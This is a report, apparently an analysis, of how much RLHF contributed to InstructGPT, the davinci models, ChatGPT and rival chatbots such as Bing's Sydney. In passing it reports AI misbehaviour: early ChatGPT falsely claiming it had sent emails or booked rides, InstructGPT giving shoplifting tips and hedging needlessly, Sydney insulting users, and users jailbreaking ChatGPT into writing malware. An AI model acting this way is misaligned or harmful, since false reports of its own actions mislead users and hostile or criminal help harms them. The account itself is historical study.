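OpenAI's SFT model benefited somewhat from preference data, since OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is the usual signal to stop. But its reward scores and its ratings from people kept improving with more training, so OpenAI trained it for 16 passes. A developer who followed the usual signal would have stopped early and ended up with a worse product. OpenAI also used the reward model to pick GPT-3's opening prompt and the FLAN and T0 versions, so preference data had some influence on every tuned or prompted model it compared with RLHF. The benefit was small, though, because a few employees reading sample answers could have made much the same choices.

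Other features of the study put the SFT model at a disadvantage. Contractors supplied 89% of its training prompts, and OpenAI produced many of those by pairing the same instruction with different worked examples. Only 1,430 came from customers. The reinforcement learning stage and the test both used only customers' prompts, so InstructGPT had trained on over twenty times as many prompts of the kind used in the test as the SFT model had.

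The demonstrations were also very short. The answers to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, or under 30 words, and half had 18 tokens or fewer. One contractor, told to use "serendipity" in a sentence, wrote only a 14-word sentence, while InstructGPT gave a definition and then a longer example. A model trained on such answers will tend to be brief, which is a disadvantage when customers mostly want it to write things for them. In a separate test of offensive language, labelers liked the SFT model's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that these were very short or degenerate.

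The 73.4% win rate therefore combines the effect of RLHF with the effect of more human labeling on more relevant prompts. OpenAI could have separated the two by spending the ranking budget on longer demonstrations for customers' prompts and tuning a model on them, but the study didn't include such a model. It would probably have narrowed the gap, though by how much is hard to guess, partly because writing a good answer takes longer than ranking several, so the same money would have bought fewer examples.

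Two objections are more obvious but matter less. InstructGPT might simply have learned the personal tastes of the labelers who judged the models, because they had also supplied the training data, but a second group who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. The test prompts also came from people using InstructGPT models, which could have been unfair to GPT-3, but the results hardly changed when OpenAI switched to prompts written for GPT-3.

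### What each stage cost

OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60. RLHF therefore needed about twelve times as much computing as SFT, but only 1.6% as much as GPT-3's original training. A company able to train GPT-3 had little reason to skip RLHF to save computing.

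The labor and engineering were a bigger obstacle. RLHF needed rankings as well as demonstrations, and it was harder to get working. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, because training one with 175 billion was unstable. With the two smaller language models, the basic version of the reinforcement learning broke down if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too high. Mixing in ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities doubled the training time. SFT used the same procedure as ordinary training, but a less experienced team might have needed many months to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF.

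### Accuracy, truthfulness and harm

RLHF's strongest result was in preference ratings. On standard tests with a correct answer, the largest InstructGPT model did about as well as the SFT model, and both often did worse than the original GPT-3. The table shows scores for prompts without examples, and its "basic RLHF" column is for the version trained without ordinary text mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Basic RLHF | InstructGPT |
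|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews (% correct) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Questions about a passage, SQuAD v2 (overlap with the right answer) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic, DROP (overlap) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Judging by these results, RLHF would not have helped a developer who wanted to sort reviews or translate product descriptions, and the basic version would have made the translations considerably worse. Anthropic's experiments had also found that preference data helped little when answers were simply right or wrong.

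Truthfulness is harder to assess. OpenAI used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic scorer rated 52% of the SFT model's answers true but only 27% both true and informative, compared with 25% for GPT-3 and 69% for InstructGPT. According to the acknowledgements in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, two researchers pointed out that the automatic scores overstated InstructGPT's improvement. When people judged the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

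By January 2022, RLHF had done little to prevent the worst answers. OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and the resulting model helped with nearly anything. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced more questions, while InstructGPT suggested wrapping food in foil and switching bar codes. When the prompt asked for offensive text, an automatic rater gave InstructGPT's answers an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the SFT model. Jan Leike told Fortune that someone could easily teach the model to be more racist or sexist because it was so good at following instructions.

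InstructGPT also accepted false premises and hedged unnecessarily. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. RLHF reinforces whatever labelers reward, including behavior that makes a product more annoying to use.

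### The models customers were using

When OpenAI announced its results in January 2022, it also made InstructGPT models the default on the API. Leike said that beta customers and OpenAI's reviewers much preferred them to GPT-3. Almost everyone took the announcement to mean that customers were now using the RLHF models from the study.

OpenAI's main instruction-following models of 2022, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were not trained with RLHF. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that the models on its API had learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later. It did so around October, in an index of models for researchers. The index listed both models as products of FeedME, which is supervised tuning on demonstrations and on answers that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. By then, people outside the company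 had spent months studying text-davinci-002 as an example of what RLHF does to a model, and some had blamed RLHF for how little its answers varied.

The models that customers were paying for through most of 2022 had been through supervised tuning on selected answers, so the customers' enthusiasm is evidence about those models rather than the RLHF models that achieved the 85% and 73.4% win rates in a study. If Jasper moved to OpenAI's newest models during 2022, it was still selling text from a model trained without reinforcement learning until davinci-003 came out in November. OpenAI had a working RLHF version by January 2022 but sold the simpler kind for ten more months. OpenAI gives no reason in the footnote. Perhaps supervised tuning was nearly as good, or perhaps it was easier to run and update.

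### How far rated-sample tuning can go

Ouyang and colleagues list imitation of the best-ranked answers among the simpler alternatives to RLHF that someone could try. It is easy to see why this might work. If $q(x,y)$ is the chance that a labeler gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the top score, then ideal training on the top-rated answers turns the old model into

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\;q(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)\;q(x,y')}$$

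Suppose a model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and labelers give the top score to 60% of good answers and 10% of mediocre ones. Out of 100 answers, 6 good ones and 9 mediocre ones get the top score, so a new model trained to copy those answers gives a good one 40% of the time. If OpenAI repeats the process with 100 answers from the new model, 24 good ones and 6 mediocre ones get the top score, and the share of good answers rises to 80%, which is most of the improvement that RLHF is meant to provide.

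Rated-sample tuning uses human effort less efficiently than RLHF. A person has to rate every answer before the model can learn from it, and the method discards ratings below 7, so the model never learns that a 2 is worse than a 6. A reward model learns from the whole ranking and can then score hundreds of thousands of new answers without further human rating. Rated-sample tuning also provides no training examples for prompts where no answer earns a 7, and those are likely to be the difficult ones.

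Davinci-002 may also have depended on RLHF. When someone asked Leike which models had written the top-rated answers, he said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were RLHF models from the InstructGPT study, davinci-002 was partly distilled from them and is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have managed without RLHF. If they were all earlier supervised models, davinci-002 is close to what OpenAI could have sold if nobody had got RLHF to work.

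### Davinci-002 and davinci-003

OpenAI's next model, davinci-003, did use RLHF, so comparing it with davinci-002 is the closest thing to a commercial test of switching from supervised tuning to RLHF. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Leike said that davinci-003 scored higher on people's preferences "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on. In Scale's test on Yelp reviews, davinci-002 did slightly better than davinci-003 when the prompt contained examples and much worse when it didn't, which supports Leike's claim.

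The differences were greater in writing. In a sample of 100 outputs, Scale's workers preferred davinci-003's explanations of its classifications about 75% of the time, although only davinci-002 was given an example in the prompt. Davinci-003 could write a rhyming poem, which davinci-002 mostly couldn't. The Decoder printed both models' answers to a request for the pros and cons of different web application frameworks. Davinci-002 named three frameworks and stated that each had pros and cons, while davinci-003 listed what they were. Most people would notice the difference, though this is a single example.

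Davinci-003's summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were also about 65% longer than davinci-002's. When Scale asked for a single sentence, davinci-003 used 42 words on average and davinci-002 used 23. Scale judged the extra text usually worthwhile but recommended davinci-002 to customers who needed brevity. Some of davinci-003's advantage in ratings may therefore come from its longer answers, which developers could have got from SFT by writing longer demonstrations.

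The two models may have differed in more than their training method. OpenAI warned in its index that its models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained by the same method could have learned from different data. The starting point is also uncertain. In *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (2023), YutongTie-MSFT, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, relayed OpenAI's description of davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model than GPT-3, and of davinci-003 as an improvement on davinci-002. It is unclear from this description whether davinci-003 had its own round of rated-sample tuning before the reinforcement learning, or a larger supply of human feedback. Newer data would normally help, so RLHF itself probably accounts for less than the full gap between the two models.

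The newer base model also complicates comparisons with the original GPT-3. Until the index came out, outsiders didn't know that davinci-002 had a different base, so they could easily credit its tuning with improvements that came from better pretraining.

Customers were already paying for davinci-002 when OpenAI released davinci-003 at the same price. They had reason to switch even if they liked the new model's answers only slightly better, so we can't tell from their switching how much more they would have paid for RLHF.

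## November 2022 to spring 2023: ChatGPT and rival chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after davinci-003. Anyone could use it for free on a web page. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

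Later counts of ChatGPT's users differ. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives more than 30 million after two months, according to two people who knew the numbers. The lower figure is safer to use, and it still means ChatGPT grew far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

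ChatGPT was the first general assistant with a mass audience, so it is the strongest evidence for the view that RLHF made language models marketable. But RLHF was only one of the differences between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 that developers had been using since 2020. ChatGPT also had a newer base model, was trained on dialogue, ran in a chat window, and was free.

### Why OpenAI released a chatbot

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the ChatGPT project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that it grew out of WebGPT, a model his team had built to answer questions with the help of web searches. People often want to ask follow-up questions, so the team decided to make the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, a base model that finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year.

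In August, GPT-4 finished training, and OpenAI's staff lost interest in the chat project for a while. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 occasionally gave amazing answers, but also made things up and sometimes produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs". According to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), some people had seen other companies' bots fail and wanted to hold the chatbot back until it could run on GPT-4, or was at least more polished. Others worried that competitors would launch first. Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release and prevailed.

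Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still called ChatGPT's success his "prediction error" in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He had expected GPT-4 to be the hit and saw the November launch as a way to test the company's servers before then. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tried the chatbot before release. But Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the product. Brockman's account is compatible with this, since he also says there were signs of demand for anyone who looked closely.

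OpenAI's staff knew better than anyone what had gone into ChatGPT, but they didn't foresee its success, so their explanations for it are partly hindsight. Jan Leike told Heaven that the team didn't know what was driving the craze and that he would love to understand it.

### What was new in ChatGPT

The base model can't explain why ChatGPT did so much better than the models OpenAI was already selling. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from those of the earlier models, but that it was more usable and better at working out what a person wanted. The base model does help explain why ChatGPT did better than anything built on the original GPT-3. For instance, Schulman's team soon found that GPT-3.5 was good at helping with code.

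Training on dialogue seems to have mattered more than the team expected. Fedus said that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using a similar method, but had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process. The conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman later explained to Patel that labelers working on the earlier models had to judge whether one text was a helpful continuation of another, which confused both them and the model. With a chat assistant, they already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality.

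This benefit doesn't depend on RLHF. People with a clearer idea of the task will write better demonstrations and rank responses more consistently. Schulman also said that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber for the user. Anthropic's researchers had worried about a similar problem with their prompted assistant. OpenAI fixed it with roughly 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do this, and the model generalized to abilities that the examples didn't mention. Those examples sound like ordinary demonstrations, although OpenAI mixed them with the rest of its data.

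Heaven calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", and some of the chatbot's best-known habits came from the people who rated its answers. The raters ranked answers that began "As a language model trained by OpenAI" highly, though nobody at OpenAI had explicitly trained the model to begin that way. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, said the model had also learned from human preferences to refuse many requests.

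Teaching ChatGPT to refuse requests may have been RLHF's largest contribution. Within weeks, users had got ChatGPT to write malware and a song about God's love for rapist priests, but Agarwal pointed out that they needed convoluted methods. When someone has to trick a chatbot into an offensive answer, much of the blame falls on that person. If ChatGPT had given such answers to ordinary questions, OpenAI might have had to withdraw it. But RLHF hadn't taught the InstructGPT models of January 2022 to refuse much, so the main change was in what the raters rewarded. Developers could also have put refusals into demonstrations, but they would have been less sure that the model would refuse requests unlike those in the data.

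The chat window made up for some of the model's mistakes. Schulman said that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Suppose a first request gets a useful answer 60% of the time, and a follow-up message fixes 60% of the failures. After two turns, 84% of users have a useful answer. But a chat window wasn't enough to attract attention. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, earlier in 2022 and generated almost no buzz, according to Techyes. The audience at Build could only watch, whereas in November people could try ChatGPT on their own problems and post the results. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots.

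Free access must explain much of how ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, because that many people would not have entered their card details so quickly for a product they had never heard of. But free access can't explain why people came back, and Meta's chatbot, which was also free and released in 2022, flopped.

Davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, so nobody can say how it would have done without the competition. It would otherwise seem a good test of how much these other changes mattered, since it had RLHF and a base model similar to ChatGPT's but no chat window, and developers had to pay for it. Davinci-002 was on sale for most of 2022 without causing a sensation, but OpenAI's rules would have made it hard for a customer to turn it into a general chatbot.

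OpenAI already had RLHF by January 2022, so the dialogue data, the chat window and the price together better explain why the boom began that November. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* compares the chatbot to Netscape Navigator, the browser that introduced most people to a web that already existed. RLHF probably mattered more after the launch, when it helped keep ChatGPT fit to stay online while tens of millions of people looked for its flaws.

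### Schulman's alternative to reinforcement learning

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that with GPT-3.5 available for fine-tuning, "you could have made something decently close", but he didn't think a single round of fine-tuning on human-written answers would have been enough. Without reinforcement learning, a developer would have wanted several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them and the model trained on the edited versions. Schulman thought this could have got "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial".

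Schulman's reason for the extra rounds was that a model has trouble fitting answers written entirely by people, even excellent ones, because it may not be capable of producing them. The SFT loss shows why editing helps. Suppose a contractor writes an answer of 100 tokens in a style unlike the model's, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.3. The loss is

$$-100\ln 0.3 \approx 120$$

and nearly all of it comes from differences in wording that no customer would care about. Now suppose the contractor edits an answer that the model wrote. The model gives 90 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.8 each and the 10 corrected tokens 0.1 each, so the loss is

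$$-90\ln 0.8 - 10\ln 0.1 \approx 20 + 23 = 43$$

More than half of this loss comes from the corrections, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes. In the next round, the model writes new answers and people correct any mistakes that remain. As in RLHF, the model learns from its own output, which is why Schulman said the procedure "looks a bit more like RL".

Schulman's alternative uses ordinary SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, but people must look at the model's outputs and decide what is wrong with them. How far this supports the claim about instruction tuning depends on how strictly the claim is read. The strictest reading rules out such human review, and Schulman was sceptical of the claim in that form.

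He is a credible witness because he co-invented PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, and had no obvious motive to play down reinforcement learning. But he was guessing, a year and a half after the event, about an experiment that nobody had run. His answer was also about the model's quality, and a "decently close" assistant that needed more human work per answer might have come out months later, or not at all if OpenAI had treated chat as a side project.

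In the same answer, Schulman said that putting a chat window on the RLHF model released just before ChatGPT would also have been "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry but worse at factual accuracy and at knowing its own limits. So in his view, a developer could have left out either the reinforcement learning or the dialogue data and still had something close to ChatGPT.

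### Chatbots from Meta and Google

Several companies had chatbots before ChatGPT. Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023), which Lambert co-wrote, compares InstructGPT with four of them. Sparrow, from Google's sister company DeepMind, and Anthropic's assistant, which later became Claude, had been trained with RLHF. Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Google's LaMDA had not.

BlenderBot 3 is the simplest case of a public chatbot without RLHF. Meta fine-tuned a base model of 175 billion parameters on 20 existing language datasets and released the chatbot online in August 2022. According to Khaleej Times, it flopped. But its base model was poor. Meta had trained it on 180 billion tokens, while Sparrow's base model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training. BlenderBot 3's fine-tuning data also resembled the public datasets that had produced poor results on prompts from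 OpenAI's customers. It would therefore probably have disappointed people even with RLHF.

Galactica, also from Meta, came out two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta trained it on scientific papers and reference works, with some instructions mixed into the original training, but did not use RLHF. Meta offered it as a tool for writing and looking up science. Scientists quickly got it to produce convincing nonsense, and Meta took the public demo down after three days.

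ChatGPT produced convincing nonsense too, and Schulman told Heaven that its tendency to fabricate was the team's biggest concern before release. RLHF may have made it somewhat more accurate, but OpenAI had confirmed this only with what Schulman called limited evaluations. The difference in reception owed a lot to what each company had promised. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and people object less to an invented fact from a playful chatbot than to an invented citation from a scientific reference tool.

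Google's LaMDA is harder to classify because it had what this report calls preference training, but not RLHF. It had 137 billion parameters and the same base model as FLAN. Hugging Face lists the data Google used to fine-tune it, including 6,400 examples for quality, 8,000 for safety and 4,000 for keeping answers tied to sources. People labeled replies as sensible, interesting or unsafe, and Google trained the model, without reinforcement learning, to score its own candidate replies accordingly and drop the bad ones.

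LaMDA was a convincing conversationalist, and became famous in June 2022 when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient. Google had built it for conversation and tested whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting, while OpenAI asked its labelers about helpfulness. Schulman thought that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were very good at chat and suited to entertainment, such as playing a character, but that they couldn't help him restructure his code. A difference in usefulness between LaMDA and ChatGPT may therefore come from what people were asked to reward, and Google could have asked for helpfulness without changing its training method.

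Google kept LaMDA closed to the general public, so its record as a product begins with Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA and opened in March 2023. The month before, an advertisement had shown Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply. Agarwal told Heaven that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right. Google had more than a year to change LaMDA's training before Bard opened, so the published account of LaMDA doesn't settle whether Bard had RLHF. Google moved Bard to a different base model within months and later renamed it Gemini.

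Character.AI, founded by two of the engineers behind LaMDA, opened to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT, and let people talk to invented or famous characters for entertainment. By March 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. That is good evidence of a market for conversation that isn't especially accurate or useful. How the company trained its early models is not well documented, so it is unclear whether this is also evidence of a market for models without RLHF.

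The two assistants trained with RLHF, Sparrow and Anthropic's, were closed to the public when ChatGPT came out. At least three laboratories therefore had a chatbot trained with RLHF by the end of 2022, and OpenAI was the one that released its chatbot to the public. Hugging Face's comparison ends with a list of open questions, including whether better supervised data could match RLHF and how LaMDA's kind of training compares with Sparrow's for safety.

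### Microsoft's Sydney

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. The Bing chatbot told users that the year was 2022 and insulted those who disagreed, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him during a long conversation. It also called itself Sydney, a codename Microsoft had used since 2020 for experiments with chatbots in India, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

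Bing's model was newer and stronger than ChatGPT's. OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, according to Techyes' *Microsoft bing sydney chatbot history ai*, and Microsoft's head of search called it "game-changing". Bing behaved worse than ChatGPT despite having a better base model and a similar chat window, so people looked for the explanation in the training done after the base model was built.

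Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with no RLHF. He made the case in a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sydney fell into repetitive loops, as base models do, and its poems were more varied than ChatGPT's. He also thought OpenAI was unlikely to hand over its RLHF data and code, and that Microsoft couldn't have built its own in the ten weeks after ChatGPT took off, although he conceded that Microsoft might have had about six months if it started when it first saw the model. Finally, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, had publicly described preparing the chatbot with fine-tuning, filters and thousands of simulated conversations with a hostile user, but had not mentioned reinforcement learning.

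Gwern's explanation for the strange conversations was that a model trained by imitation has seen few examples of how to recover from a bad exchange. Once a conversation has turned into an argument, the most likely continuation is more argument. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a normal conversation goes wrong in any one turn, and $r$ the chance that one which has gone wrong recovers in any one turn. The chance that it is in a bad state after $n$ turns is

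$$b_n = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^n\right]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and the model recovers half the time, $b_n$ never rises above 4%. If the model never recovers, $b_n$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is 6% after three turns and 26% after 15. Testers who held short conversations would hardly notice the difference between the two models. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery because the model trains on its own output, including its mistakes. Schulman's rounds of editing can also teach it if people edit conversations that have already gone wrong.

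Microsoft's experience fits this pattern. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing team, said that most sessions lasted one to three turns and that the company had only recently discovered that the model drifted in longer ones. After many rude or strange messages, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. Microsoft's quickest remedy was to limit conversations to five turns. But Parakhin also blamed a fault in how the software tagged the speakers, which could have caused the same problem in a model trained by any method.

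### Bad training or no RLHF

Some readers of Gwern's comment took Sydney as proof of RLHF's commercial value. In their view, Microsoft had used the next best method and got a product that wasn't economically viable, while OpenAI had used RLHF and got ChatGPT.

Others accepted that Sydney had no RLHF but thought Microsoft had trained it badly. One participant in the debate pointed out that davinci-002 and LaMDA had not been through RLHF either, yet neither repeated itself as Sydney did. This is a good argument against the idea that supervised tuning inevitably produces a model that behaves like Sydney. It is a weaker defence of training on demonstrations alone, because both models had learned from preference data, which Sydney may have lacked. Davinci-002 had trained on answers that people rated highly, and LaMDA had learned from people's labels.

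Microsoft also showed signs of carelessness unrelated to the training method. Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly India and Indonesia, without any complaint of this type. But the first version there used an older Microsoft model, so most of that year's use was little evidence of how the new one would behave, and users who tested a later version had posted about hostile replies in late November 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, and Microsoft went ahead. Bing also put live search results into the model's prompt, which ChatGPT didn't do at the time, so news stories about Sydney's behavior could enter a conversation and encourage more of it.

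Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggested in an article in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have tried to apply its existing RLHF to the new model and found that it didn't work. This is technically plausible, because a reward model trained on an older model's answers becomes less reliable when a newer model writes answers unlike them. If Marcus was right, Sydney is an example of RLHF failing.

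Later evidence has confirmed only part of Gwern's guess. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft said Bing had been running on an early version of it. Gwern added a note that his whole theory was now confirmed, including the absence of RLHF, but he relied on the Journal's report, and "more training" could mean several things. The journalist Charles Duhigg, who spoke to Microsoft executives, later named RLHF as part of the chatbot's preparation. Gwern said he couldn't reconcile this with Sydney's behavior and suggested that Duhigg's sources might have confused the February model with its better-behaved successors. Those successors probably had RLHF, since Parakhin wrote on 1 March that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Little or no effective RLHF seems the most likely explanation for the February model's behavior, but nobody has established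 it.

Sydney was probably viable as a product. Microsoft kept it available, whereas Meta had withdrawn Galactica. Microsoft shortened the conversations, then gradually lengthened them as the model improved. The original Sydney was apparently tolerable for searches of one to three turns, which made up most of its use. It would have been a much worse foundation for a general assistant that people talk to for an hour.

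### Comparing chatbots that differ in everything

The table puts the cases side by side, with the base models and the access people had when each chatbot first appeared.

| Chatbot | Base model | RLHF | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 175 billion parameters, little training text | No | Public | Flopped |
| Galactica | Trained on scientific text | No | Public | Demo withdrawn after three days |
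| LaMDA | 137 billion parameters | No, but people labeled replies | Closed | Became the basis of Bard |
| Character.AI | The company's own | Not established | Public | Valued at $1 billion |
| Sparrow | 70 billion parameters | Yes | Closed | No public product |
| Anthropic's assistant | 52 billion parameters | Yes | Closed | Became Claude |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Public | At least 30 million users in two months |
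| Bing (Sydney) | Early GPT-4 | Disputed | Waiting list | Kept, with shorter conversations |
| Bard | Smaller LaMDA | Not established | Waiting list | Moved to a new base model |

The public chatbots are only weak evidence for the importance of RLHF. The only one known to have had it was a great success, and the two known to have lacked it failed, but those two also had a weak base model or an unsuitable purpose. For three others, we can't tell whether they had RLHF. With so few cases and so many differences between them, the results would be much the same if RLHF had contributed nothing and OpenAI had succeeded because it had the best base model publicly available in 2022 and took the most care with its data.

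The comparison between ChatGPT and Bing is the most informative, because Bing had a stronger base model and a similar interface. A strong base model in a chat window was evidently not enough, and something in OpenAI's later training made a large difference to how its chatbot behaved under pressure. This rules out the most optimistic version of the opposing claim, that any reasonable fine-tuning of a good enough model would do. But it doesn't show whether the difference came from reinforcement learning, better dialogues, clearer instructions to labelers or another few months of testing.

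Microsoft would probably have offered the public some kind of chatbot in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never appeared, because it had been pursuing conversational search for more than six years and had OpenAI's new model from the summer of 2022. Without a competitor to chase, it might have taken longer, and the chatbot might have been better as a result. If Gwern is right about how Microsoft trained Sydney, the company was willing to release a chatbot without RLHF under its own name by February 2023, although it regretted some of what followed.

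## From January 2023: the dispute over how much RLHF sped up AI

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments, and the two traded estimates of how much ChatGPT would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

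Christiano and Habryka both had a stake in the answer. If Habryka was right, Christiano's research had helped start a race that worried them both. Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

### What Christiano and Habryka disagreed about

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that imitation learning (training on demonstrations) "works nearly as well" and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway.

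Habryka found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He estimated ChatGPT's total impact at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

ChatGPT also had a newer base model, dialogue data and a chat window, and it was free, so Habryka was wrong that RLHF was the only difference. Christiano thought these other differences mattered much more than RLHF. He thought people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, until ChatGPT showed them. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed and said this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

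Habryka thought that, without RLHF, good supervised data would have been much harder to produce and OpenAI would have had more trouble keeping the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had surely used supervised data as well, and that such data gives finer control over what a model does. "It's just that supervised fine-tuning is worse," he added. He blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on base models much weaker than GPT-3.5.

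They may have meant different things by control. A demonstration specifies every word of the answer to one prompt, while a reward model applies a general preference to new answers. A company that fears embarrassing replies needs the general preference, because it can't write a demonstration for every prompt users will try. But demonstrations can also generalize, as the 30 or so examples that taught ChatGPT what it couldn't do seem to show.

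### Good answers and bad answers

Another commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested that both men could be partly right. The commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised tuning differ modestly in how often they produce good answers, but more in how well they avoid bad ones. Companies may care most about bad answers when deciding whether to release a product.

Suppose one chatbot says something outrageous once in 1,000 requests and another once in 10,000. If judges compared a few thousand pairs of answers, the difference would change the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But at ten million requests a day, the first chatbot's company would have 10,000 outrageous answers to explain and the second's would have 1,000. Christiano had cited comparisons of davinci-002 and davinci-003 that showed "real but modest" effects. Another commenter pointed out that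 scores on ordinary tasks may reveal little about how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Sydney as an example of how badly a model could misbehave without RLHF.

Bad answers matter less to users who can discard them. One ChatGPT user in the discussion generated five answers to each prompt and kept the best. If each answer has a 40% chance of being good, at least one of the five will be good 92% of the time. A better model, with a 60% chance per answer, raises that to only 99%. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 percentage points to seven, which helps explain why copywriters and programmers were already paying for models without RLHF.

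Some readers doubted that RLHF had much to do with the excitement. One attributed it mainly to a free and convenient chat window, and guessed that imitation learning and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. On this view, the chat window started the AI race, since OpenAI had sold instruction-following GPT-3.5 models for most of 2022 without starting one.

Users' impressions were mixed. One had run several small Turing tests on davinci-002 and been unimpressed, then tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly found it better at dialogue. Another, who had used OpenAI's API most days for a year, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to davinci-002 but a much less clear one from davinci-002 to davinci-003. The two reports are compatible if RLHF helps more when people don't write careful prompts, as Scale's test on Yelp reviews also suggested.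 In that case, RLHF would have improved a public chatbot more than a frequent API user would notice.

### How $10 billion became a number of weeks

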